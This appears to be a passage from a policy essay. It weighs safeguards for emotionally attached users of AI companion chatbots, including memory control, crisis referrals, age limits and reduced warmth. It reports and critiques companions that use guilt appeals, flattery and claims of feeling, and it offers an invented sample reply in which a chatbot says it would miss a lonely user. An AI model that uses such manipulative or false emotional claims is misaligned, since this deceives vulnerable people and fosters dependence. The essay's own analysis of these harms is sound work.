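Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika ended, the comparison group's word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to De Freitas's summary of the follow-up. This suggests that regular use of a companion doesn't always create a habit, and weakens the case for limits where it assumes that companions are unusually habit-forming, as it often does. However, most participants had not sought out a companion for themselves, so the finding may not apply to heavy users.

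A time limit could also cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. A person who runs out of time on one service can open another, perhaps one with fewer safeguards. A gentler limit would stop small talk but keep crisis support available, though nobody has tested that either.

### User control of memory

An app could let users see what it has stored about them, delete parts of it or turn memory off. In China, users must be able to copy and delete their chat histories. Companies there need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise. New York's second law limits what chatbots can store about minors, regardless of what the minor chooses. Hochul said chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health".

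Memory made little difference to most outcomes in Kirk's month-long trial, though participants did not control it. So turning memory off seems unlikely to stop a bond from forming, but it may still be worthwhile for privacy. It could have a much larger and less welcome effect on someone who has a long shared history with an assistant. Deleting that history themselves might hurt less than losing it to a software update, but no study has compared the two.

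Forgetting can also conflict with other safeguards, such as checking for recurring signs of reliance, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend. A chatbot that keeps nothing about a teenager's mental health can't detect that he has sounded hopeless every night for two weeks. Regulators could allow companies to keep brief safety records separate from the memory that shapes replies, but those records would still contain some of the most sensitive information.

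### Prompts towards friends or professionals

The mildest version of this measure is a question such as "Is there someone you could tell about this?" The laws focus on emergencies. New York's first law and SB 243 both require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. China's rules require a company to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact when a life is in danger. SB 1119 requires a company to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a child.

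No known trial has tested whether such prompts lead people to contact anyone. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. These counts will show how often the notice appears, but not whether anyone called the number or was safer for it.

There is better evidence that contact with people helps once it happens, as it did for the first-year students who texted each other. But in that trial, the researchers gave each student someone to text. A prompt to contact other people leaves the user to find someone, which is a serious weakness for a person who came to the chatbot because they had nobody else.

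Some young people might also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to a chatbot if they knew it would alert their parents. The RAND survey found that many keep their emotional conversations with chatbots secret. Because serious threats are rare, many alerts could be false alarms. But alerts can give parents a chance to act. The 16-year-old whose mother wrote to Hochul had told a chatbot about his intentions but had not told his parents.

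### Age limits on open-ended companion chat

Character.AI has gone furthest among the large companion apps by banning open-ended conversations for under-18s. The company and Google have settled several lawsuits over their chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. China bans virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors, and under-14s need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. New York's second law lets minors use companions only without the banned features, so an app built around a romantic character would have to change completely or exclude minors.

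Any age limit depends on knowing users' ages. New York requires companies to offer several ways of checking age, including at least one that does not rely on government identification, and to delete the data afterwards. CCIA argues that the law should apply only to children under 13. That would protect teenagers' access to information, but it would leave out most of the minors whose deaths prompted these laws.

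No known study has measured whether excluding minors improves their well-being. The known side effect is distress among those who lose a companion. Others may have moved to less careful services or lied about their age.

Researchers could learn a good deal from the ban without running a trial. When it began, people a few months under 18 lost access and people a few months over 18 kept it, but the two groups should otherwise be very similar. If the younger group later spent more time with friends than the older group, or became more distressed, the ban would be the likely reason. Users who gave false ages would make the comparison less accurate but not impossible.

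### The measures compared

Most of the measures have not been tested in trials as companies or laws would apply them. The table marks these "no known trial" and gives the nearest evidence.

| Measure | How it should help | Evidence | Known or likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower warmth | Weaker bond, more accurate answers | Month-long randomised trial of the bond; Ibrahim and colleagues on accuracy, in tests without users | Less enjoyment; a small cut from very high warmth may strengthen the bond |
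| Less flattery | Better judgement, less pull to return | Three randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with no long-term outcomes | Users rate the replies as worse |
| No claims of feelings or experience | Less belief that the AI cares or can feel | **No known trial** of this change alone; indirect evidence from disclosure and descriptions of AI | Vague rules may discourage ordinary kindness |
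| No guilt or neediness at goodbye | Easier to leave | Randomised experiment on single conversations | Few known; an abrupt ending may seem cold |
| Not-human reminders | Less attachment to the AI | **No known trial** of repeated reminders; labels before a chat modestly reduce closeness | Possible distress in isolated users |
| Breaks and time limits | Less use, more time for other things | **No known trial** in companion apps; two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness | May cut off support in a crisis or send users elsewhere |
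| User control of memory | Less sense of a shared past, more privacy | **No known trial** of user control; turning memory on or off had little effect over a month | Loss of a valued history; warning signs harder to notice |
| Prompts towards people | More human support | **No known trial** of prompts; texting a fellow student reduced loneliness | Alerts to parents may discourage disclosure |
| Age limits on companion chat | No exposure for minors | **No known trial** | Distress at losing a companion; false ages; moves to other services |

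## Should at-risk users get fewer attunement cues?

Most of these measures would apply to every user, or to every minor. A company could instead keep its assistant warm for most people and give fewer attunement cues only to those most likely to come to harm. The case for doing so needs four premises:

1. Attunement cues strengthen the bond between a user and an AI.
2. The bond harms at-risk users more than it harms other people.
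3. Giving at-risk users fewer cues would reduce that harm without causing a greater loss.
4. Companies can identify these users in an acceptable way.

Wang and colleagues come close to this position. They regard anxiously attached people as a vulnerable group and suggest that an assistant set boundaries when a conversation moves from practical to emotional matters. But they also want it to keep validating the user's feelings, so they would remove only some of the cues. Zak Stein, a researcher whose views appear in the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, goes further and wants AI to be "boring, by design" for everyone.

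### Do the cues strengthen the bond?

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives good evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour, at least up to a moderate level, strengthens the bond. But the trial varied all the features of warmth together, so it can't show how much attunement cues contributed. The one cue it varied separately, memory of earlier conversations, had little effect.

The premise requires only a bond strong enough to affect how people feel and what they do. It doesn't require attachment in the strict sense, which the review that Dolan reported on did not find. The premise is well supported for warm behaviours taken together, but it is still mostly a guess for any single cue.

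### Does the bond harm at-risk users more?

The second premise follows almost automatically from the definition of an at-risk user. The practical question is whether the people a company would treat as at risk, such as lonely or anxiously attached users, actually are.

The evidence on lonely users is mixed. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a blog essay, describes research led by Yutong Zhang in which the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. This may be because unhappy people confide more. But the Guangzhou survey of older adults found the opposite pattern, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risks, also reports conflicting results on loneliness and dependence.

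Kirk's trial can't settle the question because its participants came from the general population. The researchers note that reports of mental health crises among users suggest ways vulnerable people could be seriously harmed. The premise is most plausible for people prone to delusions, but the main danger for them seems to be a chatbot agreeing with their false beliefs rather than sounding kind.

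### Would fewer cues do more good than harm?

This is the weakest premise because no known trial has reduced attunement cues for at-risk users and measured the effects. In Kirk's trial, people with cool chatbots had, on average, almost the same mental health after a month as people with warm ones. But the participants had no earlier bond with the chatbot, whereas many at-risk users would lose something they already rely on.

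The trial found one extra case of the dependency profile, in which enjoyment falls while sadness at parting rises, for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot. As a rough estimate, making the chatbot cooler for 1,000 users would prevent about 43 cases if it fully reversed this effect. The other 957 people would get cooler replies without that benefit. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the profile leads to, which the trial didn't measure, and on how much the cooler replies would hurt users.

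### Can companies identify these users acceptably?

Any system that looks for a rare condition will wrongly flag many people, and accuracy is not the only problem. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of adults are anxiously attached, so a company that treated all of them as at risk would change its replies for about one user in five because of a personality trait.

The premise is much easier to accept for users who ask for limits or are known to be under 18, but hard to accept for adults whom a company has classified as at-risk based on their messages. The third premise is still weaker, because even a company that could identify at-risk users perfectly would not know whether cooler replies would help them.

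### Taking warmth away from people who rely on it

An assistant that becomes less warm affects users differently from one that was never warm. The users who mourned Replika and GPT-4o were reacting to a change, and the most attached people would lose the most if a company reduced its chatbot's warmth. Nguyen and colleagues found that some users of companion apps were distressed when the AI seemed to give them too little attention or care.

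Keeping the empathy might not prevent such distress. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared 2,100 replies from GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models in 14 emotionally challenging scenarios. Empathy scores did not change, although users had called the newer models "cold" and "robotic". The comparison used GPT-5-mini, not the versions that most of GPT-4o's defenders complained about. The scores may also have missed what users valued. Either way, a company can't rely on its own empathy scores to predict whether users will feel rejected.

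Supporters of limits can reply that a company could start new users at a lower level and announce any change for existing users well in advance. Stein is hostile to AI companions, but he also opposes cutting people off. He compares helping someone out of an AI relationship to helping them leave a bad relationship with a person, and advises friends to stay in touch and expect grief.

The reply works for new users, who have no attachment to lose yet. For people already attached to a very warm companion, even gradually reducing its warmth might strengthen the bond before weakening it, since bonds in Kirk's trial were strongest at moderate warmth.

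### An adult's choice of comfort

Adults spend time on many things that do them little good, and someone who finds comfort in a chatbot may see no reason for a company to limit it. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) holds that respecting autonomy means letting users keep meaningful control over how deep and intense their interactions are. It also says agents should not foster excessive dependence. These two aims conflict when a user wants the most intense interaction available.

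Critics of the companion industry answer that users don't form these wishes independently. Muldoon and Parke argue that companies control the relationship, because they can change a companion's personality or add charges without the user's consent. Kirk's trial offers some support. People who felt sadder at the end of each week's conversations were more likely to want AI companionship in future, and this link was stronger with warmer chatbots. The researchers suggest that the kind of AI people use now may partly shape the kind they want later.

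However, friends and spouses also shape what people want, and few would say a company should therefore overrule those wishes. In their earlier paper on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues describe the problem as a conflict between a person's present and future selves. They want systems to help users recognise patterns in the relationship that those users would not endorse on reflection.

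This suggests asking people when they are calm. A user who decides on a Sunday afternoon that the assistant should be less chatty after midnight has set their own limit, even if they resent it at two in the morning. If the company decides for them, it acts paternalistically and needs much better evidence of benefit than it has now. The autonomy objection is weaker for removing guilt-tripping, because hardly anyone asks for it except users who deliberately choose a possessive character. It is also weaker for children, whom society already protects from some of their own choices.

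### Cold replies in a crisis

A user in despair may read a suddenly formal reply as rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) calls the resulting damage "abrupt refusal secondary harm". It describes a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation, leaving the user distressed and isolated. The paper is a viewpoint with no new data, and this example comes from a single anonymous post.

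Ni and Yang propose that a chatbot should end such conversations in stages. It would explain its limits before any crisis. In a crisis, it would acknowledge the user's distress, explain the relevant rule in plain words, offer at least two safe options and plan the next step with the user. Nobody has tested whether this helps. Some of the sample wording also brings back the behaviour that limits are supposed to remove. In one line, the chatbot proposes a step "within what's safe for both of us", which implies that it could be in danger too.

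It seems safer for an assistant to acknowledge feelings in any emotional conversation than to lift the limits on attunement cues only when a user is in crisis. If the assistant were warm only towards users in crisis, some might learn to exaggerate their distress. It would also have to recognise every crisis, including those that people only hint at. The crisis objection is therefore a strong reason not to remove all attunement cues, but hardly a reason to keep claims that the AI is lonely or hurt.

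### Privacy, stigma and secrecy

A company must assess a user's psychology before it can adjust its replies to it. Wang and colleagues found traces of attachment anxiety even in messages about homework, so users could reveal it without knowing. A record of which users seem anxious or dependent would be valuable to advertisers and dangerous to those users if it leaked.

Being labelled "at risk" could add to the shame some users already feel. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) quotes someone who used Character.AI to get out of bed on a bad day and found it "too embarrassing" to tell people. Giving at-risk users fewer cues could also be unfair, because two people could send the same message and get a kinder or cooler reply depending on how the company had classified them.

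Treating people differently can be fair, as when a good teacher or therapist adapts to each person. But therapists adapt with the patient's informed consent and are accountable to their profession, and Ni and Yang point out that chatbots have neither safeguard. A company could come closer to informed consent by asking users about their needs instead of inferring them.

It could also make the adjustment secretly, which would spare users an upsetting label but mislead them about why the assistant had changed. If a user asked "Have I done something wrong?" and the assistant denied that anything was different, it would be lying. Wang and colleagues demand disclosure from companies that profile users, which would rule out a secret adjustment.

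The limits would probably still work if users knew about them. People respond to a chatbot's warmth even when they know it is a machine, so they should also respond to less warmth when they know the reason for it. Deciding how to tell them is harder. Telling someone "We have made your assistant less friendly because you seem dependent on it" could hurt them more than the change itself. A general explanation to all users at sign-up would be gentler.

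### Four policies

Only one of the four policies below, limits for flagged users, depends on all four premises.

| Policy | Needs psychological profiles? | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same moderate level for everyone | No | All users, slightly | "Moderate" may be the level that creates the strongest bonds |
| Limits only for flagged users | Yes | Flagged users, including many who are not at risk | Relies on the least certain premises |
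| Settings chosen by the user | No | Those who choose badly | Dependent users may choose the warmest setting |
| Remove cues that exploit need, keep responsive ones | No | Few, mainly people who enjoy needy characters | May leave much of the bond in place |

**Giving everyone the same level of cues** is simple and treats people equally. But Kirk's results show that a company can't simply pick the middle of the range. It would have to test several levels on its own model and probably choose one below the peak. Stein's principle is a stricter version, in which people, not machines, provide praise and affection. For example, an AI tutor would tell the teacher that a child was doing well, and the teacher would congratulate the child. This could work in a school, but it offers little to an adult who has no one in the teacher's role.

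Limiting attunement cues only for users flagged as at risk would leave most people's assistants unchanged, but it would concentrate the risk of a painful withdrawal on the most attached users. *Frictionless Love* (2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts and found that signs resembling behavioural addiction varied with the role an AI companion played. This finding doesn't show that the role caused the signs, since people who want a romantic companion may differ from those who want a coach. The paper recommends stricter rules for high-risk roles, such as romantic partners. These rules would not require profiling users, and a regulator can check what roles an app offers far more easily than it can check a user's state of mind.

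**User settings** respect autonomy best. Namvarpour and colleagues also favour user control, including control over memory, the ability to take data elsewhere and support for leaving. Some assistants already let users choose a friendly or professional tone, but Kirk and colleagues warn that these seemingly superficial choices can change how people see AI and how much they want its company.

The people who most need fewer attunement cues may be the least likely to choose a setting that reduces them. In Wang's survey, about 39% of participants said they found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, and those with more attachment anxiety were more likely to say this. The default setting therefore matters, because many users will never change it.

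De Freitas recommends **removing only the cues that exploit need**. He says the aim should not be to prevent attachment, which can be beneficial. He would keep consistent availability, validation and empathic replies, but remove simulated distress, guilt appeals and language that restrains users from leaving. Knox and colleagues similarly advise against expressions of vulnerability, fear or suffering that trigger people's protective instincts, unless they serve a clear purpose that outweighs the harm.

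Muldoon and Parke would probably find De Freitas's policy too mild because it leaves in place the constant affirmation that they think helps keep people dependent. They disagree partly about what validation does. If it gives people the confidence to act elsewhere, as De Freitas hopes, he is right to keep it, but if it mostly brings them back to the app, his policy misses the main problem. The evidence that chatbots act as a secure base is weak, and so is the evidence that validation alone makes people dependent.

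The policy's main advantage is that it would do little harm if De Freitas is wrong. Users would lose the pleas and guilt-tripping but keep the parts of a reply that comfort them. The policy also doesn't require companies to classify users secretly, and they can combine it with user settings. On present evidence, that combination is easier to defend than limits for flagged users, though it may reduce dependence less than its supporters hope.

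### An illustration: a message at two in the morning

Suppose a lonely man writes to an assistant at two in the morning, "I can't sleep. Nobody else listens to me." He and the replies below are invented, but his situation is not unusual. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used AI in a mental health crisis. About a third had no professional or friend available at the time, and a third feared that people would judge them. One had nobody to turn to except the boyfriend she was having problems with.

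The assistant could reply in three ways:

- **Full attunement, with claimed feelings and need:** "I'm so glad you came to me. It breaks my heart that nobody listens, especially after the week you've had. I'm always here, and I'd miss you if we stopped talking."
- **Cues removed:** "Difficulty sleeping is common. Options include a relaxation exercise, contacting a friend tomorrow or calling a helpline."
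- **Attuned, without claimed feelings or need:** "That sounds very lonely, especially at this hour. Are you safe tonight? I'm an AI, but you can tell me what happened, and if you like, we can work out how to say it to someone you know."

The first reply would probably comfort him most at that moment, because it is the warmest and seems to come from someone who cares. The second might feel impersonal. In De Freitas's experiment, a caring companion relieved loneliness much more than a formal assistant did. The third reply should keep much of the comfort, since people rate AI replies as highly empathic even when the AI claims no experiences. But no study has compared these three replies, and he might find "I'm an AI" painful. The question about safety is worth asking even though he hasn't mentioned suicide. Ajmani and colleagues cite research that suicide attempts peak between midnight and three.

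The first reply fails on honesty. As far as anyone knows, the assistant cannot be heartbroken and would not miss him. The reply also treats it as fact that nobody listens to him, which may be only how he feels tonight. The second reply contains nothing false, but it addresses his sleeplessness and ignores his loneliness. The third acknowledges how he feels without confirming that everyone has failed him.

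The first reply also gives him two reasons to come back, comfort and a duty to someone who would miss him. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users who believe a chatbot has emotional needs can develop an illusory sense of mutual obligation. Chen and Hiniker interviewed young adults whose companions told them they were needed and called the relationship irreplaceable. "I'm always here" is harder to judge because it is roughly true and De Freitas would keep the availability it describes, but beside "I'd miss you" it sounds like a promise between partners.

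The second reply gives him little reason to return to this assistant. He might turn to a friend, but at two in the morning he is at least as likely to open a warmer app, or to conclude that even the machine doesn't listen. The third reply could still strengthen the bond, because it answers him kindly at an hour when nobody else does, but its offer to help him talk to someone he knows might limit dependence. The mental health experts Ajmani and colleagues interviewed stressed the importance of human contact in a crisis, and the researchers recommend that chatbots act as a bridge to it.

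Whether the third reply works as a bridge depends on what he does afterwards. If he messages his brother, it has helped him do something he found hard. But the same warm reply has become part of the problem if he writes to the assistant every night for a month and contacts nobody. The assistant could then say, "You've written most nights this month, and we haven't found anyone else you can talk to. Could we work on that tonight?" It would have to remember the earlier nights to say this, and he should be able to decide whether it does.
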